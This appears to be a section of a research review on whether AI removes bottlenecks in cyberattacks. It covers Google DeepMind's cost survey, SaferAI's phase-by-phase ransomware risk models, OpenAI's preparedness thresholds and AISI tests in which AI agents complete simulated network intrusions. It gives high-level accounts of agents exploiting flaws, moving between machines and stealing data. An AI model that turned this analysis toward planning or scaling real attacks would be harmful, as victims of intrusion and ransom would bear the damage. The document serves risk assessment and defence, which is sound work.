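Rodriguez and colleagues applied the search for bottlenecks to AI in March 2025. They begin with what they call the cost collapse argument, which holds that sophisticated attacks have been rare partly because some phases take months of expert work that few groups can afford. Their main example is finding a zero-day flaw. If AI can do this work cheaply, many more groups will be able to attempt such attacks.

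Like the weakest-link argument, the cost collapse argument implies that making an already cheap phase cheaper matters little. It is more alarming because it assumes that AI will make the expensive phases cheaper too. To check whether this is happening, Rodriguez and colleagues propose a method similar to the one economists use to measure inflation. They would keep a "basket" of typical attacks, update it as criminals change their habits, and track how much AI lowers the cost of each.

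The framework has four stages. To choose which attacks to include, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of major incidents. They selected attack types that were common and harmful and that AI seemed likely to help with: phishing, malware, denial of service, zero-day attacks, intercepting traffic between two parties, and two common ways of exploiting website flaws.

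The 12,000 cases show what attackers wanted from AI, such as more persuasive emails or information about published flaws, but not how much the answers helped. Several of the seven types are methods rather than complete attacks. For example, a thief who uses a flaw in a website to steal a customer database still has to find a buyer for it.

Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for the bottlenecks. They went through detailed incident reports from Mandiant, a Google company that helps organisations recover from breaches, and listed the obstacles for each type of attack. For zero-day attacks, these include finding the flaw, building an exploit that works reliably, using it before the software's maker issues a fix, and keeping it secret. For denial of service, they include generating enough traffic and staying anonymous. The list doesn't show which obstacles are large, so the researchers also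 asked experts to estimate the cost of each phase.

### Pricing an attack phase by phase

The survey borrows its approach from *Breaking the Cyber Kill Chain by Modelling Resource Costs* by Haga, Meland and Sindre (2020), who wanted to estimate what an attack costs when there are few real incidents to learn from, as with new technology. Their model combines the kill chain with attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the things needed to reach it. The central idea, set out in Haga's thesis, is that an attacker must acquire all the resources an attack requires. The model assigns each resource to a phase. Defenders can then look for measures that raise the total cost until the attack is no longer worth the money.

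The evidence for the model is feedback from people who tried it, and Meland and colleagues called it work in progress. They found it most accurate for specific attacks and weaker where there are many possible ways in. This weakness matters for AI because an attacker who needs every item on a list pays for all of them, but one who needs only one item pays just for the cheapest. Suppose a group can get into a company with a stolen password for $5,000 or with a new exploit for $20,000. If AI cuts the price of the exploit to $6,000, the group saves nothing, because the password is still cheaper. If AI cuts it to $1,000, the group saves only $4,000, though the exploit's price fell by $19,000.

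Rodriguez and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating the cost of attacks that had already happened. They chose 13 very damaging ones from 2010 onwards, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the Equifax data breach. Ten Google security experts whose work involves attacking systems each assessed two of the attacks. For each phase, they estimated the days of work and other expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat the attack without AI. A second expert then commented on each estimate or compared it with their own. The researchers valued the labour at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

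| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Ten percent is a low threshold, since an equal split among seven phases would give each 14%. Even so, the average attack had only two or three bottlenecks.

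The table is weaker evidence for the weakest-link argument than exploitation's small share of the cost, a tenth, suggests. In the kill chain, exploitation means triggering an exploit that already exists. Building the exploit belongs mostly to weaponization, by far the most expensive phase, which also includes writing the malware that the exploit delivers. The survey doesn't separate these two jobs, so the work at which AI has improved most could account for anything from a small part of an attack's cost to nearly half of it.

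Amdahl's law suggests that a group with a fixed budget could afford about 1.6 times as many attacks of this kind if AI did all the weaponization for free, and about 2.2 times as many if AI did the reconnaissance too. These would be serious increases, but costs would collapse only if AI took over most of the attack chain.

For less skilled groups, these figures probably understate the change. The experts estimated costs for an attacker who can do every phase. A group with no one who can write an exploit can't carry out the attack, even if that phase is a small share of the cost, and an AI that writes exploits could make the attack possible. The survey also covers only attacks that worked, so, as in the earlier example of the ransomware group's hours, it leaves out the effort attackers spend on the early phases of failed attempts.

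The sample has only 13 cases, so a single case can distort the averages. Actions on objectives cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign. The cases were also chosen for the scale of the damage, so they may be poor evidence about an ordinary ransomware attack on a company with 300 employees.

### Testing a model on the bottlenecks

In the framework's last two stages, testers design tasks around the bottlenecks and measure how much a model reduces the cost of overcoming each one. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 capture-the-flag tasks from the testing company Pattern Labs, which had kept them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training. The model could use up to 30 commands per task. It solved 11 of the 50, including half of the easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones.

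It scored 40% on operational security, 30% on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploitation. These percentages rest on so few tasks that one more success would have doubled the exploitation score. They fit counts of 6 out of 15, 3 out of 10, 1 out of 9 and 1 out of 16, which add up to 11 out of 50.

The model failed because it mistyped commands, fell back on generic strategies, and got stuck trying small variations of the same idea. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it did better at operational security because those tasks depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. If so, the high score mostly reflects how the tasks were built and doesn't show that avoiding detection was easy for AI. They concluded that AI at the time could mainly help attackers work faster and at a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

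Models have improved a lot since then. On one of OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In Irregular's more recent tests, GPT-6 Astra did far better on exploitation than on evasion. These sets of tests use different tasks, so their scores can't be compared directly, but exploitation was the weakest skill in an earlier set and the strongest in a later one. A list of the phases where AI is weak can evidently go out of date in little more than a year. The survey of costs should stay current for longer because it covers people working without AI.

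The framework was meant to end with a "cost differential score", a measure of how much a model could cut the cost of attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues published success rates and a heat map of possible savings, but no figures for how much cheaper any attack had become or how likely a whole attack was to succeed. An agent could pass separate tests on every phase and still fail to use what it learned in one phase during the next. This is a reason to test agents on cyber ranges and to build risk models that combine the phases. Like the kill chain itself, the survey and the tests leave out ransom negotiation and money laundering, which are close to the phases where the studies of spam and bank fraud found bottlenecks.

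### When attacks provoke a reaction

The Golden Gate Institute raised the same complaint about money laundering, and added that Google DeepMind had not considered how attackers and defenders would respond to each other. The institute based its own analysis on its experts' judgement and had much less data, but it tried to estimate how many more attacks there would be, which the cost survey does not do.

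Part of the answer is what the institute calls "thermostatic" effects, which are reactions that grow stronger as attacks increase. For instance, people may become harder to fool after a wave of AI-written phishing. Police may also take more interest, though the institute expected this only if attacks became much worse. Florêncio and Herley had described the same kind of reaction to password theft, with browsers blocking more phishing sites and banks putting more effort into detecting fraud as the theft spread.

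The rate-limiting phases, which get harder the more often attackers do them, depend heavily on the type of attack. Simple denial-of-service attacks are limited by the supply of easily hijacked computers for sending traffic and of profitable victims without protection. The institute expected AI to do little about either. Subtler versions imitate real visitors, for example by filling in a website's forms, and somebody has to adapt them to each site. That work used to be a bottleneck, but AI can do it, so the institute expected these attacks to increase.

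For targeted phishing, the institute listed five bottlenecks: choosing targets, writing convincing messages, gaining higher privileges on a machine, lateral movement, and finding the valuable data. The list did not include the initial break-in. Attacks that only need to persuade someone to send money skip several of these steps, so the institute expected agents to increase those attacks first. It thought fully automating lateral movement might require AI as capable as a human expert at most tasks. Agents have since completed simulated attacks on corporate networks, so that bottleneck may be easing sooner than the institute expected.

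The institute says AI must help with all the rate-limiting phases before attacks rise significantly. This is a version of the weakest-link argument, and whether it is right depends on how strongly each of those phases limits attackers.

As an invented example, suppose that the nth attack in a week costs 10n dollars in finding a victim and another 10n in laundering the money, and that each attack brings in $20,000. Attackers will stop at 1,000 attacks, because the next one would cost more than it earns. If AI makes finding victims free, they will stop at 2,000, even though laundering is as hard as it was before. But if the launderers can't handle more than 1,000 cases a week at any price, the number of attacks will stay at 1,000. So AI has to help with every rate-limiting phase to increase the number of attacks only if the limits are fixed. Where a phase just becomes gradually more expensive,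 help with another phase can still produce many more attacks.

The shortage of money mules in 2011 looks like a fairly hard limit on attacks, at least in the short run. Nobody seems to have measured whether a shortage of ransomware negotiators or skilled operators imposes a similar limit today.

### What OpenAI's thresholds treat as a bottleneck

OpenAI has written this reasoning into its rules for releasing models. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines levels of capability at which the company must add safeguards. A model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks by automating either whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of flaws.

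The word "including" comes before these two, so they appear to be examples rather than a complete list. On a literal reading, a model that removed another bottleneck, such as the shortage of ransom negotiators, could also be rated High.

Because OpenAI wrote "or" rather than "and", a model that is excellent at exploits can reach the threshold even if it is poor at staying hidden. This makes sense if many attackers lack exploits, or if OpenAI would rather add safeguards too early than too late. OpenAI's stated concern in the framework is that AI will increase the volume of existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The framework doesn't set out a way to measure whether exploitation is holding attackers back, although the definition depends on this.

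The framework covers the ability to connect the phases mostly under a separate category, "long-range autonomy", which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It lists this category as a subject for further research and sets no High or Critical threshold for it.

In December 2025 OpenAI explained the High level in looser terms. A model would qualify if it could either develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Assisting with an intrusion takes much less capability than automating one, so under this description a model could be rated High for helping skilled people through a phase it couldn't manage alone.

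The next level, Critical, requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. As with the previous level, meeting one condition is enough. A model qualifies if it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from end to end when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI restated this definition and announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached Critical. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

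Later that month OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, the Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It kept using the existing thresholds in the meantime. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. It cited Astra's ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. That matches the exploitation half of the definition. Under the framework's wording, Irregular's 52% score for GPT-6 Astra on evasion could not have prevented the rating.

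## What do risk models that multiply the phases find?

OpenAI's thresholds apply to a model's abilities one at a time. Risk models are attempts to estimate the combined effect of those abilities: how many attacks would succeed if criminals had the AI, and how much damage those attacks would do. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, made one of the first detailed attempts. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published nine models, each of which multiplies the chances of success in each phase. In the model they describe most fully, no single phase improves enough to change the overall chance of success much, but small improvements in five phases together double it.

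### Nine attacks

Each model combines a type of attacker, a target and a way of attacking. The attackers range from an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to the top cyber unit of a leading state. In the simplest scenario, the amateur uses phishing to redirect a company's invoice payments. Two scenarios involve very small criminal groups, one stealing data with bought passwords and the other stealing passwords to sell. Larger gangs take websites offline or use ransomware against a small or large company. State-level attackers cut off a regional electricity company or a much bigger one, and the top unit steals weapon designs from a defence contractor.

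Murray and colleagues turned the attack types on Google DeepMind's list into complete attack scenarios. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to give more than negligible help, so it is unsurprising that the models showed AI helping in most of them.

Every model has the same basic formula:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using incident data, case studies and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses 40 real flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report them. The researchers typically asked how likely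 a phase would be to succeed if the attacker's AI could solve a certain task and all the easier ones.

The results cover two levels of AI capability. "State of the art" means the best scores available in late 2025, about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. "Saturated" means an AI that can reliably do every task in both benchmarks.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for the scenario of ransomware against a small company, discussed their estimates in a workshop and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the experts, prompted to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a network defender. Each expert, real or simulated, gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value from each of that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Repeating this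 many times produced a range of possible damage for the year.

### Which phases must succeed

SaferAI's phases are the tactics in ATT&CK, which had 14 at the time. A risk model includes a phase only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack, so the attacker must succeed at every one. The model for ransomware attacks on small companies includes 11 phases.

The model leaves out persistence, which means keeping a way back into the network. According to a 2022 figure that Murray and colleagues cite, ransomware groups did this in 82% of observed attacks. But a group that finishes quickly may not need it, and one analysis put the average time from break-in to ransom at about 17 hours. The model also leaves out credential access (stealing login details such as passwords) because it overlaps with gaining administrator rights, which the model already includes.

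The third omission matters more to the weakest-link argument. Murray and colleagues consider evading the company's defences essential, but they give it no probability of its own, because getting caught already lowers the odds of the other phases and would be counted twice. As a result, readers cannot tell from the model whether evasion is the weak phase. If AI is bad at hiding, the experts have to account for this when they estimate the odds of running code or moving through the network.

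Within a phase, an attacker may have several methods, and the models combine these by one of three rules:

- AND: every method must work. For example, the attacker must find the other machines, the shared folders and the files.
- OR: one success is enough, and the attacker can try them all. To gain administrator rights, for instance, an attacker can use a software flaw or stolen passwords.
- CHOICE: one success is enough, but the attacker can try only one method per attack.

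Suppose one method works 50% of the time and another works 40% of the time, independently. The phase succeeds 20% of the time under AND and 70% under OR. Under CHOICE, it succeeds 50% or 40% of the time, depending on which method the attacker picks. If AI raises the second method's success rate to 80%, the phase succeeds 40% of the time under AND, 90% under OR, and either 50% or 80% under CHOICE. The same improvement doubles the phase's probability of success under AND but raises it by less than a third under OR.

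The phases themselves are always joined by AND. In the small-company model, the only method of initial access is exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing system. An attacker who fails at this cannot buy a password instead, because attacks with bought passwords belong to a different scenario.

### Ransomware against a small company

The attackers in this model are a gang of about ten people who have roughly $1 million and use ransomware supplied by a larger criminal group. Their targets have 75 to 250 employees, so they are a little smaller than the furniture wholesaler. The gang both steals and encrypts the targets' data.

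Murray and colleagues treat reconnaissance and the preparation of tools as certain to succeed. Their most likely values for the other nine phases multiply to

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.064

so about 6.4% of attempts succeed technically. The first factor is initial access, given that the gang has already found a company with a vulnerable system. After it come execution (running the gang's own code), gaining administrator rights, exploring the network, lateral movement, collecting data, keeping control of the compromised machines, exfiltration and impact. Impact here means encrypting the files and disabling recovery.

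To save the experts' time, the researchers did not ask for new estimates for phases that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. That leaves five phases for AI to improve. The table uses the simulated experts' most likely values, and its last two columns show the odds of the whole attack succeeding when only one phase is changed.

| Phase | No AI | Late-2025 AI | Saturated AI | Whole attack, only this phase at saturated level | Whole attack, only this phase perfect |
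|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% | 8.2% | 10.7% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% | 7.7% | 12.8% |
| Administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% | 7.5% | 9.1% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% | 7.0% | 9.8% |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| Whole attack | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% | | |

The weakest-link argument holds for each phase taken alone. Even an AI that never failed at initial access would raise the success rate by only two thirds, and the improvement that the simulated experts expected in that phase raises it by 28%. But the saturated AI improves at all five phases, and gains of 28%, 20%, 18%, 9% and 5% compound to 107%. It therefore doubles the success rate without excelling at any one phase.

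The 6.4% does not include the chance of getting paid. Murray and colleagues estimate that 30% of victims pay, so only 1.9% of attempts earn any money. The 30% is the lowest figure in the chain, and AI hardly changes it. The simulated experts' most likely values were 34% with late-2025 AI and 30% with saturated AI. Their stated reason was that payment depends on the victim's finances, backups, insurance and policies. The human experts disagreed more. Some thought AI could help by finding more damaging data or writing more persuasively in a foreign language, while others expected professional negotiators to be far better than the AI.

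Payment is therefore the weakest link in this model. But if every technical phase always succeeded and the payment rate stayed at 30%, the share of attempts that earn money would still rise almost sixteenfold.

The 6.4% figure also depends on which phases the researchers chose to count as necessary, because each added phase that can fail lowers the result even if real attacks haven't changed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a gang that fails to steal any data can still encrypt files and demand money, but their model counts this as a failure. Without the requirement to collect and exfiltrate data, the success rate would be 8.4%. If the model kept that requirement and also required persistence, with an 80% chance of success (an invented figure), the rate would be 5.1%.

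Multiplying the most likely values does not give the most likely product because the ranges are wide and lopsided. In the simulation for late-2025 AI, the most common success rate was 1.6%, and 90% of the results fell between 0.4% and 15%. The estimate without AI is well inside that range.

### How many attempts can the gang make?

Murray and colleagues estimated that each gang makes 200 attempts a year, with a plausible range of 75 to 500. They defined an attempt as trying an exploit on a vulnerable system, because counting internet scans would produce far larger numbers. Good records of failed attempts don't exist, so they worked out the figure in three ways.

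The first was labour. They assumed that half of attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and the last quarter take ten days and may succeed:

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 days

They rounded this up to five. With six of the ten members working on attacks, the gang could make six attempts a week. The researchers thought this unrealistic for such a small organisation and halved it, which gives about 150 a year.

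For the second estimate, they took past reports of three or four successful attacks per person per year and assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed, which implies 350 attempts. For the third, they assumed that a gang needs about one payment a month to stay motivated, which implies 400. Both estimates use a rough 10% success rate, and using the model's own 6.4% would raise them to about 550 and 625. At 200 attempts a year, each gang in the model receives about four payments, a third of what the researchers thought it needed.

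The labour estimate does not quite fit the model either. Suppose attempts that fail at initial access or execution take one day, those that fail later take five, and complete attacks take ten. In the model, 70% of attempts fail at initial access or execution, 24% fail later, and 6% succeed, so the average attempt takes only 2.5 days. With saturated AI, the average rises to 3.5 days because more attempts get past the early phases. The gang would therefore achieve about 1.5 times as many successes per day of work, not twice as many, unless AI also saved it time.

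It probably would, but how much depends on where the time goes, and the sources of the estimates conflict on that. In the baseline model, the slow parts are choosing victims, working by hand inside the network, deploying the ransomware and negotiating. The human experts in the workshop said that finding flaws and writing exploits took the most time. If they are right, AI that is good at exploits would free much more of the gang's time.

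Murray and colleagues saw no shortage of victims, because there are tens of millions of small companies and many of them install fixes slowly. The expert on the Golden Gate Institute's panel remembered groups running out of vulnerable organisations within a couple of weeks. Both could be true if many companies are vulnerable but few are open to any one exploit.

In the simulated experts' most likely estimates, saturated AI raises the number of gangs that carry out this kind of attack from 10 to about 18, and attempts per gang from 200 to about 250. Multiplying the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the success rate gives 128 technically successful attacks a year without AI, about 270 with late-2025 AI and nearly 590 with saturated AI, which is 4.6 times the figure without AI. Roughly half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) comes from a higher success rate and half from more attempts.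 An analysis of the attack chain alone would miss the increase in attempts.

### Results across the nine scenarios

Late-2025 AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most in the amateur's invoice fraud, and saturated AI increased it further. In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage, late-2025 AI reduced the expected damage.

That fall probably says little about attackers. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled groups or slow them down, and they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. A narrower range can lower an average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the models use a curve whose mean is

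(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the number of gangs could be anywhere from 1 to 40 and is most likely 10, the mean is 13.5. If an expert narrows the range to between 5 and 15 but still considers 10 most likely, the mean drops to 10, and the model's damage estimate falls by about a quarter.

Of the four factors in the formula, the one that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts thought more attempts would attract more police attention and require more infrastructure. A simple product leaves out such limits on capacity.

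Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, a method of dividing credit among factors that act together, to see which phases contributed most to the higher success rates. When factors multiply, each one's share is proportional to the logarithm of its improvement. By this method, initial access accounts for a third of the gain from saturated AI in the table above, execution a quarter, administrator rights 22%, lateral movement 12% and impact 7%. Across the nine scenarios, the researchers single out execution, impact and initial access as gaining most, and their detailed results add lateral movement and administrator rights. Initial access was among the most important phases in many scenarios but contributed negatively in some.

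The simulated experts often mentioned narrow bottlenecks, and thought attackers would become much more capable once AI got past them. In the large electricity company scenario, they thought that late-2025 AI could not give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could. This reverses the usual weakest-link argument, in which AI is already good at exploitation but struggles with the later phases. For the small-company attack, the human experts similarly expected the odds of initial access to stay flat as AI improved, then jump, then level off.

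The bottlenecks in these models also differ from those in Google DeepMind's cost survey. In the survey, preparing the attack tools was the largest expense on average. In SaferAI's ransomware model, the same work has a 100% chance of success because the gang can get exploits and ransomware from others, so it cannot be a bottleneck. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, prefer likelihood to cost because they think it may apply to more kinds of risk. But a phase can be both expensive and almost certain to succeed. Making such a phase cheaper would increase the number of attempts, and SaferAI's models include this effect only if the experts raise their estimates of that number.

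### How far to trust the estimates

In the ransomware scenario, both human and simulated experts gave estimates. Their probabilities for the phases differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But for quantities such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. The human experts therefore predicted a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. This disagreement about how many people would attack and how much damage each successful attack would do matters much more than whether the phases multiply to 10% or 13%.

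Agreement on the phases is only partly reassuring. Only nine of the 43 people the researchers approached took part, and one of them gave a figure for the AI-assisted case that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. In the other eight scenarios, a language model supplied all the estimates of AI's effect, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

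BountyBench tests the exploitation of real software, so it is relevant to initial access, but neither it nor Cybench fits lateral movement well. The researchers used Cybench for ransom negotiation, partly because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well a gang could encrypt files. An expert who learns that an AI can solve a hard cryptography puzzle has little reason to expect it to negotiate better. The small improvements in the later phases may therefore partly reflect what the benchmarks leave out, and a test of negotiation could have produced a different weakest link.

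The scores are also old. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on Irregular's exploitation tasks suggests that the saturated level describes current AI better than the late-2025 level does. But the saturated level was not meant to describe an AI that can also carry out long attacks on simulated networks, as some now can, and the risk models have no setting for such an AI.

### Multiply the phases or ask for the total?

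A commenter on the forum LessWrong, very likely Fabien Roger, questioned whether multiplying the phases helps. Jakub Krys, one of the SaferAI researchers, addresses him as Fabien, and Roger has also written on the forum about methods of risk estimation. The commenter suggested describing the new AI to cybersecurity experts in detail and asking them how much annual damage they expect. He doubted that one can learn much from benchmark scores about the likely impact of a model such as Claude Mythos Preview.

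His main objection was that the factors affect one another. If attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them. If companies lose a lot of money, they will improve their defences, and each further attack will bring in less. A model that estimates the factors separately and multiplies them can miss both effects.

SaferAI's figures show how strong the first effect could be. In the baseline, each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. Doubling the success rate would raise this to about $430,000 per member. The researchers assume that a Russian cybersecurity professional earns around $30,000, so other criminals would have a good reason to switch to ransomware. The model includes more gangs, but only as many as each expert thought to add, and it does not recalculate the number when profits change. Companies in the model also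 never react by changing their defences.

Krys agreed that treating the factors as independent was a limitation, and thought the biggest drawback of such models was probably that they are static. Statistical tools could link the factors, but someone would have to estimate how strong each link is, and poor estimates might make the model worse. He was not confident that asking experts for the total would solve the problem, because they would have to work out all these effects in their heads.

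He also defended the narrow questions. Experts had told SaferAI that these were easier to think about, and a standard textbook on the subject cites studies in which breaking a question down improved the estimates. However, he did not know whether the improvement remains when the answers are multiplied together. His other reason was that the separate factors show where the risk comes from. An expert's single figure for annual damage would not show whether lateral movement or payment limits the attackers.

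Krys had mentioned that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The commenter thought this was a bad reason to prefer such questions, arguing that if experts agree about every phase but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the phases combine, and a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. Krys replied that the experts might instead be imagining different attacks, which a precise scenario prevents. He hoped to collect estimates for both the phases and the total, and use the totals to find where the detailed models were unrealistic, but SaferAI had lacked the time and money to do so.

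The commenter has the better case on total damage, because a surge of new attackers could easily outweigh the differences between phases. But the weakest-link argument is about the phases, so direct estimates of damage can't test it.

Multiplying many probabilities can also give a result that is far too low, as Erik Jenner described in a discussion of surveys about existential risk from AI. Some people give answers near 50% because anything else feels overconfident, and some forget to assume that the earlier steps have already succeeded. Nine phases at 50% each would give an attack a 0.2% chance of success. Conversely, questions that offer many alternative routes to an outcome can make it look too likely. SaferAI reduces the risk of an underestimate by starting from baseline figures and asking experts to assume that the previous phase worked. Any underestimate that remains would make the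 attack chain look harder to complete than it is, and so favour the weakest-link argument.

### Berkeley's Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends Bayesian networks as a more flexible way to combine the evidence. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that feed into it. When there is new evidence about one variable, such as a test result or an incident report, the network updates the probabilities for the others.

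SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but very simple ones. The odds of success in each phase depend on the AI's benchmark score and on success in the previous phase, and any failure ends the attack. Murray and colleagues note that their networks therefore can't be used to answer other questions, such as how likely one phase is to succeed given success in another. A fuller network could allow for partial success, or include a variable for how careful the company is and let it affect every phase, which made a large difference in the earlier illustration. But a fuller network would require estimating more numbers, which was Krys's objection to linking SaferAI's factors.

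Jackson and colleagues apply their approach to phishing. They look at how AI affects the realism of messages, the choice of targets, the automation of attackers' infrastructure and the volume of attacks. They also consider how AI helps stop phishing, whereas SaferAI's models hold defences constant. Since phishing is only one part of most attacks, the case study does not test whether attackers who succeed at it would go on to achieve their final aim.

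Jackson and colleagues want to improve the thresholds at which AI companies must act, many of which they criticise for relying only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios. The thresholds they compare treat the attack chain very differently. A model could cross Amazon's threshold by helping a moderately skilled person find valuable flaws and automate their exploitation, even if it could do nothing else. Meta's thresholds describe outcomes, such as automated attacks on well-protected networks or large-scale fraud, so a model that failed at one essential phase would not meet them. Jackson and colleagues offer a method for setting thresholds but don't propose one, so their work provides no second estimate for checking SaferAI's figures.

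## Have AI agents completed whole attack chains in tests?

AI agents have completed most of an attack chain in tests, from connecting to a company's network to stealing data or taking control of its administrator accounts. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack. By December two OpenAI models were taking over a much better defended network in every run that wasn't cut short. The tests cover the beginning and end of the chain least well. AISI connects the agent to the network before the attack begins, and none of the tests ends with anyone paying the attacker.

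### Turning plans into commands

In early 2025, agents often failed at single commands. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, mistyped them in Google DeepMind's tests. Brian Singer, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues worked with Anthropic to get around this problem, using a system called Incalmo. IDM's *AI Systems Can Execute Autonomous Cyberattacks* describes the work. A language model set the strategy, and specialised agents carried out low-level jobs such as scanning the network and deploying exploits. The model could order a search for more machines without writing the commands. With this help, models exploited flaws, installed malware and copied out data without a person directing them.

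Singer called the scenarios constrained and controlled. But the result suggests that models could already plan better than their scores indicated, and that much of the difficulty was in turning a plan into working commands. Software written around the model removed that difficulty, so attackers did not have to wait for a better model.

The models that AISI tested a year later needed less help. They worked in a standard loop, in which they reasoned, ran a command and read the result, and they had ordinary security tools.

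### AISI's first two ranges

AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent must copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. On the way, it must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and take programs apart to see how they work.

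The steps fall into nine milestones, which run from reconnaissance to full network takeover in an AISI chart reproduced by The Decoder. AISI counts how many steps each run completes, so an agent gets credit for partial progress. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. When the record of earlier work gets too long for the model to read at once, the software condenses it.

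The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, according to The Decoder, but it went unsolved for longer than the first range.

Older models such as GPT-4o stalled early in The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of its 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 runs in its first published results and 3 of 10 in a later AISI report. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covered the first results.

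That later report, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first time any model had completed Cooling Tower. The rise from three full runs of The Last Ones to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better nearly one time in five. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never had, and that makes a real improvement more likely.

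Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have not got as far. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that China's GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both open-weight models were cheaper to run, however. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but that only helps if some of them get past the point where the model usually stalls.

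A long chain seems to be harder than its length in human hours suggests. Six of AISI's separate tasks should take an expert 8 to 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Yet it finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 runs, with a far higher token limit. If an agent's odds depended only on the length of the work, a model this reliable at 8 to 12 hours should usually manage 20. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI has few human timings for them, but the gap is large.

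### Where did the failed runs stop?

The compounding model introduced earlier gives every step the same chance of success and ends the run at the first failure. If 3 runs in 10 finish all 32 steps, that chance is

p = 0.3^(1/32) = 0.963

A run completes at least k steps with probability p^k, so the average number of completed steps should be

p + p² + … + p³² = 18.3

Mythos Preview averaged 22.

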